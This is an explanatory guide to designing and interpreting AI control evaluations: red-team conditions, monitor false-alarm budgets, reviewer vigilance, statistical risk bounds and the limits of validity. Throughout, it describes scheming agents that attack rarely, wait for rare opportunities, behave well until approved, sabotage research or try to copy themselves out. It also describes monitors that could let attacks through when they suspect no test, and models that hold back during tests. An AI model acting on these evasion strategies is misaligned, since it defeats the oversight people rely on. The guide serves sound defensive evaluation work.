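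Finally, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving red teams extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in far more effort. The company could tell the red team everything about the safeguards, or loosen the thresholds so that the system is easier to attack. If the safeguards still hold, the company has some margin for attacks that the red team missed. If they fail with loosened thresholds, the company has to test them again at the real thresholds before drawing a conclusion.

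Together with the checks on the model's effort, these conditions give a reader eight things to look for:

| Condition | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- |
| The red team is skilled and varied | Nearly all the attacks are versions of one idea |
| It knows at least as much about the safeguards as the agent could learn | The agent can open files at work that the red team never saw |
| It had enough time | Its best success rate was still rising when the test ended |
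| It gains by succeeding | Its members earn the same whatever happens, or own shares in the company |
| It is independent of the defenders | The same people built the safeguards, or the defenders could rule out attacks they disliked |
| Nobody tuned the safeguards to its attempts | Old attacks stop working after an update, but slightly different ones get through |
| It had extra advantages | It had only the knowledge and time that the agent would have, and faced the normal thresholds |
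| The model really tried | The testers used instructions alone, counted refusals as failed attacks, or saw worse work in attacks than in honest tasks |

Some of these signs are more serious than others. A red team without extra advantages may still be competitive, though it leaves no room for error. If the model did not try, a pass is invalid, however good the people on the red team were. Even a red team that meets every condition may have missed the best attack, so any risk estimate must still allow for that.

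The invented company finds three of the signs. Its red team consisted of employees who held shares, and their practice attacks were still improving in the last of their four weeks. The agent attacked from written instructions, without being trained to attack. The red team knew the monitor's instructions, which the agent cannot open, but that advantage cannot make up for an agent that may have been holding back.

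All three problems suggest that 1% is too low. The company could hire an outside team, pay it for each success, and give it enough time for its results to level off. The team should train the agent on worked examples of the attacks before the final runs. If the success rate stays near 1%, the company will have much better reason to rely on the pass. If it rises to 10%, the original 1% was mostly due to a weak attacker.

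## Checking the honest work and the defenders

A red team can order a model to attack without spoiling the result, but ordering the defenders to be vigilant would spoil it. The company wants to know whether a reviewer would notice an attack during normal work, which depends on how the reviewer usually works as well as how well they can work when they try. A control evaluation is therefore partly a test of the defenders' propensities, and an artificial setting can distort that part of the result. The honest work in the test also needs to be chosen carefully, because it determines how many false alarms the defenders have to deal with.

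### The number of alarms

With 10,000 tasks a day, a false alarm rate of 1% gives the invented company 100 reviews a day. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 25 hours, about a full day's work for three people. If a real attack comes once every 30 days, the reviewers see about 3,000 false alarms for each attack.

They see a much larger share of real alarms in the test than they would at work. Suppose the testers mixed 300 honest tasks with the 300 attacks, and that all 270 catches began with an alarm. The monitor would have raised 270 real alarms and about 3 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would have been real. At work, with the same monitor and threshold, about 0.03% of its alarms would be real.

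Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags a share f of honest steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags an honest task of n steps at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.08% and n = 50, the formula gives 3.9%, which accounts for the 4% that Redwood Research found in BashArena. If the mistakes cluster in a few awkward tasks, the monitor flags fewer tasks than the formula predicts.

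Redwood doubts that a company could check even 4% of its agent's work, and considers 1% or 0.1% more plausible. For the invented company, with tasks of 50 steps, these budgets would mean:

| Share of honest tasks flagged | Reviews a day | Highest false alarm rate per step | False alarms per real attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 400 | 0.08% | 12,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.02% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.002% | 300 |

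Published results usually come from the high end of this range. With GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor, Redwood measured a safety score of 74% at the 4% budget. A smaller budget requires a stricter alarm threshold, so the monitor would catch fewer attacks, but Redwood could not confidently measure how many fewer without far more runs. If a model did each of BashArena's 637 tasks honestly once, the monitor would flag about 25 runs at 4% and, on average, fewer than one at 0.1%, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

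A reader can therefore estimate their own review load by multiplying the false alarm rate at which a paper counts its catches by the number of tasks their agent does. At the 5% that Olmo and colleagues used, the invented company would have 500 reviews a day. If it has the staff for only 100, it can't expect the catch rate reported at 5%.

### The mix of honest tasks

A false alarm rate is an average over different kinds of work. Suppose the invented company's monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of routine bug fixes, but 5.5% of jobs that change permissions or move data. If a tenth of the honest tasks in the test were of the second kind, the overall rate was 1%:

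0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

If such jobs make up 30% of the real work, the rate is 2%, and the reviewers get 200 alarms a day instead of 100.

The company could then make the monitor less sensitive, but it would miss more attacks. It could have its reviewers read a random half of the alarms, which would cut the catch rate from 90% to 45% if every catch depends on somebody reading the alarm. Or the reviewers could spend half as long on each alarm, but the test did not measure the effects of doing so. An unrepresentative set of honest tasks can therefore make the safeguards look better at stopping attacks than they are, even if every attack in the test was realistic.

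The false alarm rate is one of the easiest parts of a control evaluation to get right, because the company can run the monitor on records of its agent's real work, without any attacks or simulation. If the agent does 10,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, a day's records would produce about 10 false alarms and a month's about 300. The records might include a real attack or two, but that would hardly change the measured rate. The company should repeat the measurement when it installs a new agent, since a new model may take more steps or write code that the monitor is more likely to flag.

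### How people miss rare targets

By the time an alarm that matters arrives, its reviewers have just dismissed thousands of others. Psychologists have studied similar situations in medical screening and airport security. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in displays somewhat like the ones baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly finding nothing give up each search sooner.

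Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, reproduced the effect, then removed most of it by letting people correct their answers. Their 20 volunteers looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. The other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4%, 10% and 10% in the same three conditions, and these differences were not statistically significant. Apparently, people had often noticed the tool but answered too fast.

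Hasty key presses are probably a minor problem for someone who spends 15 minutes on an alarm, so studies of professionals are a better guide. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately medical image readers detected disease. But when Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. That would be consistent with readers telling sick from healthy equally well at every prevalence but requiring more evidence when disease was rare.

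The most relevant evidence for control evaluations comes from a hospital study of radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The planted cases raised the share of cancers in that work from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 planted cancers that the radiologists had missed in their daily work.

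As Evans and colleagues acknowledge, the two readings differed in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists knew that the later session was a study with no patients waiting for results. That makes it harder to isolate the effect of prevalence. But both differences often apply to reviewers in a control evaluation, who know they are in a test and see many attacks. The combined gap of 18 percentage points is therefore relevant to them, though 50 cancers is a small sample and spotting a tumour is a different skill from reading an agent's commands.

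Players also missed rare items more often in an airport screening game with a large number of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on how people fall for online deception, likewise describes attackers as having the advantage when attacks are infrequent.

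But the effect does not always appear. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had ten radiologists look for three kinds of lesion in 2,000 lung images each. The radiologists missed 1.5% of the cancers, which appeared in 2% of the images, and 4.3% of a harmless kind of lesion that appeared in 40%. The researchers think knowing which lesions were serious protected the radiologists from the effect. This might give a company some reassurance, because its reviewers also know what a disaster looks like. However, the task was easy, and half the images contained some lesion, so the radiologists never had long stretches of finding nothing.

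Feedback also seems to strongly affect how people respond when targets become rarer. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls when 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. People who were told after each answer whether they were right missed a larger share of the targets when they were rarer. Without feedback, people's miss rate did not reliably change, but they raised more false alarms. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had found a similar pattern when 803 people judged pictures of skin lesions. People who received feedback missed a larger share of melanomas when they were rarer. Those without feedback missed a slightly smaller share, but the difference was not significant.

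Expertise does not seem to remove this dependence on feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), both experts and novices adjusted their standards to the frequency of abnormal cells only when they received feedback. But expertise may change which way people adjust. When hip fractures became rarer in *Hip fracture or not?* (2023), experts became less willing to report a fracture, while non-experts became more willing.

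A company's reviewers get feedback on only some of their decisions. They learn that an alarm was false when they investigate it and find nothing, but they may never hear about an attack they wrongly dismissed. Wolfe describes the same imbalance at airports, where screeners can open a suspicious bag but probably get no feedback on a weapon they missed. None of these experiments establishes how reviewers respond to thousands of alarms with such incomplete feedback, so a company has to measure it.

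### Tests in which half the cases are attacks

If half the cases in a test are attacks, reviewers are likely to perform better in the test than at work. Even a small decline at work could let many more attacks succeed. Suppose the invented company's reviewers recognised all 270 flagged attacks in the test, but would dismiss a fifth of them in ordinary work. The catch rate would fall from 90% to 72%. If the monitor blocks a step until a reviewer approves it, and each of the 54 wrongly approved attacks then causes the harm, the number of successful attacks would rise from 3 to 57 and the success rate from 1% to 19%, even though the attacks and the software are the same.

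Some tests leave out the reviewers. BashArena's scores, for example, don't account for reviewers who fail to recognise an attack. That is acceptable for comparing monitors, but a company that relies on human review has to test its reviewers separately.

A company could copy the method of Evans and colleagues by mixing recorded attacks from the test environment into the reviewers' normal stream of alarms. If 1% of the alarms are planted, a company with 100 alarms a day gets one planted attack a day, or about 30 a month. Attacks would still be about 30 times as common among the alarms as in the company's real work, but the test would be much closer to an ordinary day than one in which nearly every alarm is real. The recordings have to resemble the company's own tasks, or the reviewers will soon learn to spot them. Somebody also has to step in before a planted attack sets off a real emergency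 response.

Planting attacks permanently might keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is mixed. In a study described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with weapons common only in the fourth. They found more of the weapons in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, but reports that mixing known targets into the search and giving feedback afterward can reduce it. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the ones people later had to find. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, inserting known targets worked no better than having two people screen each image.

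These results suggest that planted copies of last year's attack may do little to prepare reviewers for a new one. They also suggest that reviewers may be unusually alert for a while after a test full of attacks, so the company should not use the following week to measure their ordinary performance. If it decides to plant attacks permanently, the planting becomes one of the safeguards, and the test result no longer applies once the planting stops.

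### AI monitors that recognise a test

A language model monitor that judges each task separately and remembers none of the others can't become less vigilant after thousands of harmless tasks, so it should avoid the human form of the prevalence effect. But it might recognise test transcripts as easily as GPT-5.2 did in the study by Williams and colleagues, and its verdicts might change as a result. Evaluation awareness can therefore matter for a monitor, even though it does little harm in the attacking model.

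A monitor that recognises a staged scene could skew the test in either direction. It may become more suspicious, because a staged scene probably contains an attack, and the test then overstates how many attacks the monitor would catch in real use. Or it may treat the harm as fictional and let it pass, and the test then understates how many it would catch. In real use, a monitor might also mistake a genuine attack for an exercise, much as Mythos 5 took real people for part of a simulation.

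A company can check whether the monitor reacts to staging by giving it similar honest tasks from the test environment and from the company's own records. If the monitor flags 4% of the staged tasks and 1% of the real ones, it is probably reacting to the staging, unless the tasks differ in some other way. The company can test this more directly by showing the monitor the same transcripts with and without a line stating that they come from a test. If its suspicion scores barely change, being told about the test has little effect on it, though it may still react to subtler signs. If attacks score much higher with the line, the company should treat a high catch rate in an obviously staged environment with caution.

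A monitor capable of scheming is a worse problem, because it could catch attacks when it suspected a test and let them through at other times. The test's catch rate would not reveal this. Redwood's proposal to use only a weak, trusted model as the monitor avoids the problem. A company that uses a stronger model needs to let the red team control the monitor as well as the agent.

### What the usefulness measure assumes

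Safeguards can make a system safe by making it useless, so control evaluations usually report how much useful work remains. Redwood uses a scale on which 0 is the performance of the weaker trusted model and 1 is that of the stronger untrusted model. Suppose the trusted model passes 40% of the checks on its work, the agent passes 60% without safeguards, and the agent passes 55% with them. The usefulness of the system is then:

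(55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75

Testers measure usefulness while the agent behaves honestly. The safety result comes from the worst attack policy the red team could find, so it holds whatever the model's motive. But the usefulness result does depend on motive, because it comes from a model that is trying to do good work, and a model with other aims might not try.

One participant in an online discussion of control research thought this undermined a main selling point of the method. Control is supposed to let people get useful work even out of a misaligned model, but most studies never measure whether it does. They count catching the model as a win for the blue team, even if the company would get no further work from it. The company could retrain the model, but then it would again depend on being able to train an aligned one. If it could not, it would just keep finding that its model was misaligned.

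A researcher involved in Redwood's work replied that this was mostly correct, but that the measure still makes sense for the attacks Redwood had studied. In those tests, the harm doesn't depend on the quality of the work. For example, a model assigned programming tasks tries to install malicious software while doing them. A red team that wants its model to stay in use has it attack rarely and behave like an aligned model the rest of the time. The company would then get the same amount of work from a schemer as from an honest model.

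The critic was not persuaded, because this holds only if preventing further attacks after a catch is reliable and has almost no downside. The critic imagined a company that, after a few weeks, catches its model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Months of panic, retraining and outside audits follow, and the model returns under restrictions that make it less useful. The company may then have to repeat the whole process. The researcher conceded that how useful a model is after it is caught depends on how well such remedies work.

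Another participant defended the practice for a different reason. If the red team also controlled the ordinary work, it could make the model answer every task wrongly, and usefulness would fall to zero. That seems unrealistic for a model whose training has rewarded it for doing tasks well.

The size of the disagreement depends on how long a caught model stays out of use. Suppose the invented company's agent attacks once every 30 days and the safeguards catch 90% of its attempts. The first catch comes after about 33 days on average. If the company then replaces the agent with the trusted model for 90 days, and retraining does not change the agent's aims, the agent is in use only about 27% of the time. Its average usefulness over the whole period falls from 0.75 to about 0.2, even before counting the harm from successful attacks. If retraining makes the agent honest, the company loses the agent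 for 90 days only once.

The critic is therefore right that the published number does not predict how much work a schemer would do. It is a good measure of how much the safeguards reduce an honest agent's useful work, and a company can use it to compare two sets of safeguards on that basis.

The measure fails when bad work is itself the harm, because an agent that returns subtly wrong research can't also be doing that research honestly. The Redwood researcher accepted this limit and said that a separate line of research measures how much useful work people can get from a model that is trying to sabotage that work. A company that wants agents to do safety research needs that kind of result, because an honest model's score doesn't show how much of a dishonest model's research the company could use.

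## Turning the counts into an estimate of risk

In the invented company's test, 3 of 300 attacks succeeded, the safeguards caught 270, and 27 failed without anyone noticing. These counts are not yet an estimate of risk, because luck may have affected the result, a real agent might attack more than once, and the test may have been a poor guide to real use. The company has found faults in its environment and red team, so suppose it has corrected them, repeated the test and got the same counts.

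### Luck in the test

Even if the attack and the safeguards stayed exactly the same, another 300 runs might produce one success or six. The allowance for luck is easiest to work out when every attack fails. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

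p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. A company that saw no successes in 300 attacks couldn't rule out a success rate of about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. After 60 operations without one, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

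When some attacks succeed, the company can use the exact method in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. The method gives the success rate at which a test would produce that many successes or fewer only 5% of the time. For 3 successes in 300, that rate is 2.6%. This is a one-sided upper limit, since the company only needs to know how high the rate could be.

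The company can now say with 95% confidence that at most 2.6% of such attacks succeed. This means that if the rate were higher, fewer than one test in 20 would turn out this well, not that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 2.6%.

The limit applies to one attack policy. If the runs had been split among ten plans, with 30 runs each, and one plan had produced all three successes, that plan's success rate could be as high as 24%, and the rate for any one of the other nine could be as high as 9.5%. The company should use a first batch of runs to pick the best plan and then run that plan 300 times on new tasks. Using new runs also corrects for the chance that the plan did best in the first batch by luck.

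Adding limits like these together can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose the company tests ten different attacks 300 times each and none succeeds. The 95% limit on each attack's success rate is 1%, and adding the limits suggests that an agent trying every attack once could have a 10% chance of success. But if the ten rates really added up to 10%, 3,000 failures in a row would be almost impossible. The 95% limit on their sum is only about 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine such limits, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that it can backfire when they use the limits to make decisions. For further calculations, the company should use its best estimate and report the limit next to it.

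### Repeated attempts

An agent with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if it gets many attempts. If nothing stops it after a failure, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the success rate per attempt. Over 100 attempts, that chance is 63% if s is 1%, and 93% if s is at the upper limit of 2.6%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from putting 313 harmful requests to several language models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

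If the first catch ends the attacks, the risk is much smaller. Let d be the chance that the safeguards catch an attempt. With probability 1 − s − d, the attempt fails quietly and the agent tries again. To succeed on the third attempt, for example, it must fail quietly twice and then succeed. Adding up the chances for every possible attempt gives:

s + (1 − s − d)s + (1 − s − d)²s + … = s/(s + d)

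For the invented company, this is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. The quiet failures affect how long the contest lasts but not who is likely to win it, so only the other 273 runs matter here. With 3 successes among them, the 95% upper limit is 2.8%.

The formula also reveals a danger that the success rate hides. Suppose a very cautious attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, gets caught 0.3% of the time, and otherwise fails quietly. In a test of 300 runs, it would probably never succeed, so it would look better for the company than the attack that succeeded three times. But an agent that kept trying it would have a 40% chance of succeeding before it was caught:

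0.002/(0.002 + 0.003) = 40%

An agent that would need about 200 attempts on average to either succeed or get caught has plenty of opportunities if it handles 10,000 tasks a day. A reader should therefore compare the number of successes with the number of catches, and be suspicious of a test in which most attacks neither succeeded nor were caught.

### When attempts are not independent

These formulas assume that every attempt has the same odds, whatever happened before, and s/(s + d) also assumes that a catch stops the agent before its next attempt. If people don't read the alarms until the next morning, an agent could make 50 attempts in the meantime. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, even if every failed attempt set off an alarm.

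An agent can also learn from failures that nobody notices, so its tenth attempt may be better than its first. Or the attempts may all exploit the same weakness in the safeguards. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update has introduced a flaw that lets every attack succeed, and no risk otherwise. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent. If the flaw exists, all 100 succeed. The company should therefore check whether its successes came from the same task, version or hour before it uses the formula.

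Shared features also make the test itself less informative. Testers often produce many runs from a few templates, and runs from the same template tend to have similar outcomes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per template and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the company made 10 runs from each of 30 templates and ρ was 0.1, its 300 runs would provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The limit after a test with no successes would then rise from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final figure.

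Published results don't always include the data needed for such a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the report did not include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

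A more fundamental problem is that an attacker may behave well during the test and attack after it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no amount of passive observation can rule this out. Suppose a test approves an honest system with probability 95%. An attacker behaves like an honest system until it is approved, then causes harm in 1% of the next 10,000 unsupervised tasks. The expected number of harmful events is 0.95 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 95, and a stricter test reduces it only if it also approves fewer honest systems.

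Singh also simulated this strategy. In one simulation, an attacker interfered with the information that several cooperating robots used to plan. Once the attacker had waited for approval, the robots planned moves that would bring them closer together than a set distance in 34 of 36 runs. The rule of three would have been useless there because the rate during the test was unrelated to the rate afterwards. A control evaluation avoids this problem by ordering the model to attack during the test, provided the model seriously tries.

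### How many runs a claim needs

Kaur's July 2026 paper sets out three conditions for inferring anything about real use from a safety test. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from luck. The test inputs must represent the inputs in real use. Good performance must also extend beyond the examples in the test, so that a good result doesn't only reflect learning how to pass it.

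To work out sample sizes, Kaur compares two hypotheses, such as a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%. A clean run, meaning one with no harmful result, is more likely if the rate is 0.5%, so it shifts the odds towards that hypothesis. After n clean runs, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by (0.99/0.995)ⁿ. The table gives the number of clean, independent runs needed for different claims. In each column, the alternative is half the stated rate.

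| Claim | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system with the higher rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers a mistaken approval a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. For any claim, a rate one-tenth as high requires about ten times as many runs. If 100,000 runs is the practical limit, developers can't even halve the odds when the rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that they should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

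The invented company's 300 runs would have barely met the 5% standard for a rate of 1%, and only if no attack had succeeded. Three did, which multiplies the odds of a 1% success rate relative to a 0.5% rate by about 1.8.

In a worst-case test, the attacks don't have to be as common as in real use or have the same motives, but the environment and the honest tasks still have to match real use. Kaur found that prompts in public safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' messages. This mismatch would be a serious flaw in an estimate of everyday behaviour, but it matters much less in a test of deliberate attacks.

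A worst-case test also weakens the requirement that its results apply to untested attacks, because it only needs a competitive red team.

The sample-size condition stays the same, but every run now counts toward it because every run contains an attack. If an agent attacked in one task in a million, testers would need about 300 million ordinary tasks to learn as much about how often its attacks succeed as they would from 300 attacks they ordered.

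### Sampling rare events more often

Under some attack policies, the agent waits for a rare opportunity. Suppose it attacks only when a task lets it edit both a payroll program and the program's audit log, which happens in 1 task in 2,000. A random sample of 300 tasks would usually contain no such opportunity. The testers know the policy, so they can collect 300 suitable tasks and run the attack on those.

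If 30 of these attacks succeed, the success rate is 10% when the opportunity arises. The testers then multiply that rate by how often the opportunity arises, and find that the agent would attack successfully in 0.005% of all tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, it would get five opportunities a day and succeed about once every two days if nobody stopped it. This method is called importance sampling: the testers make the rare case common, then give each result less weight to correct for that.

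Researchers have also applied the method to rare outputs of a model. Angell and colleagues altered models so that harmful answers became more common, sampled from the altered versions, and reweighted each answer to correct for how much more likely the alteration had made it. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chances of events as rare as one in a billion, though only in small models. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, 95% of their estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

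This method fails if the altered model rarely takes one route to the event. Suppose a model could delete a database in two ways, each with a chance of one in a million, and the alteration makes only one of them more common. The estimate will usually be about half the true risk. If the other route does turn up, its large weight will make the estimate far too high. Checking only how often the altered model produces the event doesn't reveal this problem, which Yang and colleagues consider a central difficulty.

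Another approach uses the riskiest requests in a small test to predict how a model will behave across many more requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made such forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Both approaches are good for estimating how often a model misbehaves by chance. They are poorly suited to an agent that chooses when to attack, because its attacks don't follow the frequencies in the sample. Reweighting the sample also can't account for attacks that the red team never found.

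### The chance that a premise is false

The limits so far assume that the environment matched real use and that the red team was competitive. The rule of three accounts only for chance in the sample, so if the testers used the wrong attack in all 300 attempts, the true risk could be higher than the limit.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. A risk calculation tells the reader how likely the catastrophe is if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

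P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the environment or the red team was inadequate, and that the risk of harm would then be 50%. With the 1.1% risk from the test, the company gets:

0.9 × 1.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 6%

Five of the six percentage points come from the possibility that the test was inadequate. The company has to choose both new figures by judgement, so it should try several values:

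| Chance that a premise is false | Total risk if harm would then have a 20% chance | If 50% | If 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 15.8% | 30.8% |

Ord and colleagues argue that when the measured risk is extremely low, uncertainty about the test suggests that the real risk is higher, because almost any other value would be. In other cases, the uncertainty could just as well mean that the real risk is lower. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

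Their reply is a little weaker for a control evaluation that measures 1.1%, since the real risk could plausibly be well below that. But the real risk could be only about one percentage point lower than the measured figure, and it could be nearly 99 points higher.

A 10% chance of a serious flaw may be a reasonable estimate even for careful testers, because careful work still contains many mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most were slips in rounding or copying, so the 11% does not directly measure how often conclusions are wrong.

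The doubts also add up. If each of three premises has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 27% if the doubts are independent, and could be as high as 30% if they aren't. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through one small part of an argument that an AI system couldn't cause serious harm through cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. They expected this to be very hard, especially for components that involved judgements about the future.

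Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a similar allowance when they read a measured risk below 1% as 5% to 20%, though they did not derive the range from a formula. If a failed evaluation would mean a 50% risk, their range implies a roughly 8% to 39% chance that the evaluation had failed. The invented company's risk estimate of 6% is near the low end of their range. If the company had three independent doubts about its evaluation, each with a 10% chance of being right, its estimate would be about 14%.

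Running the same test more times would hardly help. If the company ran the attack another 30,000 times without success, the total would fall only from 6% to about 5%. Halving the chance of a false premise would reduce the total to 3.5%, so the company should spend its money on a better red team or a closer match between the test and its real systems.

The company can treat the red team's search as evidence about whether a better attack exists. As Kaur points out, a hundred attempts by an expert count as one trial of the search if each builds on the last. Suppose a red team finds a serious weakness 90% of the time when there is one, and wrongly reports one 10% of the time when there isn't. If the company initially puts the chance of a weakness at 50%, one search that finds nothing lowers it to 10%. A second such search by an independent team lowers it to about 1%.

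The company could estimate the 90% by hiding known weaknesses in a copy of the safeguards and counting how many the team finds. The rate of false reports matters just as much. If the team reported a weakness 85% of the time when there was none, one unsuccessful search would lower the estimated chance of a weakness only from 50% to 40%. A second search adds much less information if both teams have the same blind spots.

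The company's 6% is still the risk if the agent attacks, so a 20% chance of an attack would bring the overall risk down to about 1.2%.

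## Stating the result and deciding when it lapses

The invented company's 6% applies to one agent doing certain work under certain safeguards, and anyone who relies on the figure needs to know which agent, work and safeguards those are. Most managers will see only a one-line summary of the test, which can easily overstate the result.

### What a pass and a failure each support

If a company's safeguards pass, it can say that they hold against attackers up to the strength of its red team, under the conditions of the test. It can't say that the agent is trustworthy, because the red team ordered the attacks and nobody saw what the agent would have done without those orders. If the safeguards fail, the company has learned that there is a way past them, but not that its agent or any other would use it.

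A pass is harder to establish than a weakness, because it is partly a claim about attacks that nobody tried.

Fixing a weakness doesn't turn a failure into a pass. If the invented company blocks the commands used in the three successful attacks, it still needs to test the safeguards against new attacks that the blue team has not seen, to find out whether they have improved more generally.

In the following table, the first three statements overstate a pass and the other three overstate a failure:

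| Overstatement | What is wrong with it | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our coding agent is safe." | The test did not examine what the agent tends to do. | "Our safeguards held in 99% of attacks by a well-informed red team." |
| "The safeguards catch 99% of attacks." | 27 of the attacks failed without raising an alarm. | "The safeguards caught 90% of attacks, and another 9% failed unnoticed." |
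| "The safeguards have passed, so we can install the next model." | The next model may be better at attacking. | "The safeguards passed with the current model." |
| "The agent sabotaged the company in 1% of tests." | The red team told it to. | "When ordered to attack, the agent succeeded 1% of the time." |
| "The agent will destroy 100 databases a day." | This treats all 10,000 daily tasks as attacks. | "The test did not measure how often the agent would attack." |
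| "Nobody can use agents like this safely." | The test covered one set of safeguards. | "These safeguards miss this attack, so we will change them and test again." |

### The range of validity

Engineers limit their safety claims by stating a design basis, the conditions for which they have rated a system as safe. If an elevator is rated for 1,000 kilograms, the manufacturer has to show that it is safe at every load up to that limit, and a trial run with two passengers would not be enough. The building's owner has to keep heavier loads out.

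A control evaluation needs a range of validity for the same reason. The company should decide which conditions to allow and then test the worst of them, such as the longest tasks and the busiest days. Afterwards, somebody has to make sure real use stays within those limits.

Traffic is an easy limit to overlook. If the invented company goes from 10,000 tasks a day to 40,000, a false alarm rate of 1% produces 400 false alarms a day, and its three reviewers can check only 100 of them. Higher traffic also helps an agent that waits for a rare opportunity, because an opportunity that occurs once in 40,000 tasks would come up every day instead of every four days.

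The range should also include a maximum false alarm rate. If the monitor interrupts honest work much more often than it did in the test, employees may quietly change its threshold or find ways around it. The safeguards in use would then be weaker than the ones tested, even though the documented software would still match the test.

Several kinds of change can end the range of validity, and they don't all require a complete new test:

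| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model, or more training for the old one | It may carry out attacks that used to fail, or know more about the safeguards. | The whole test, including training the model to attack |
| New permissions or tools | They make new attacks possible. | Attacks that use them, and the false alarm rate on honest work that uses them |
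| More traffic | Reviewers fall behind, and rare opportunities come up more often. | The measurements of review time and accuracy, and the risk estimate |
| Longer tasks | The agent has more chances to attack, and the monitor raises more false alarms. | Attacks and honest work at the new length |
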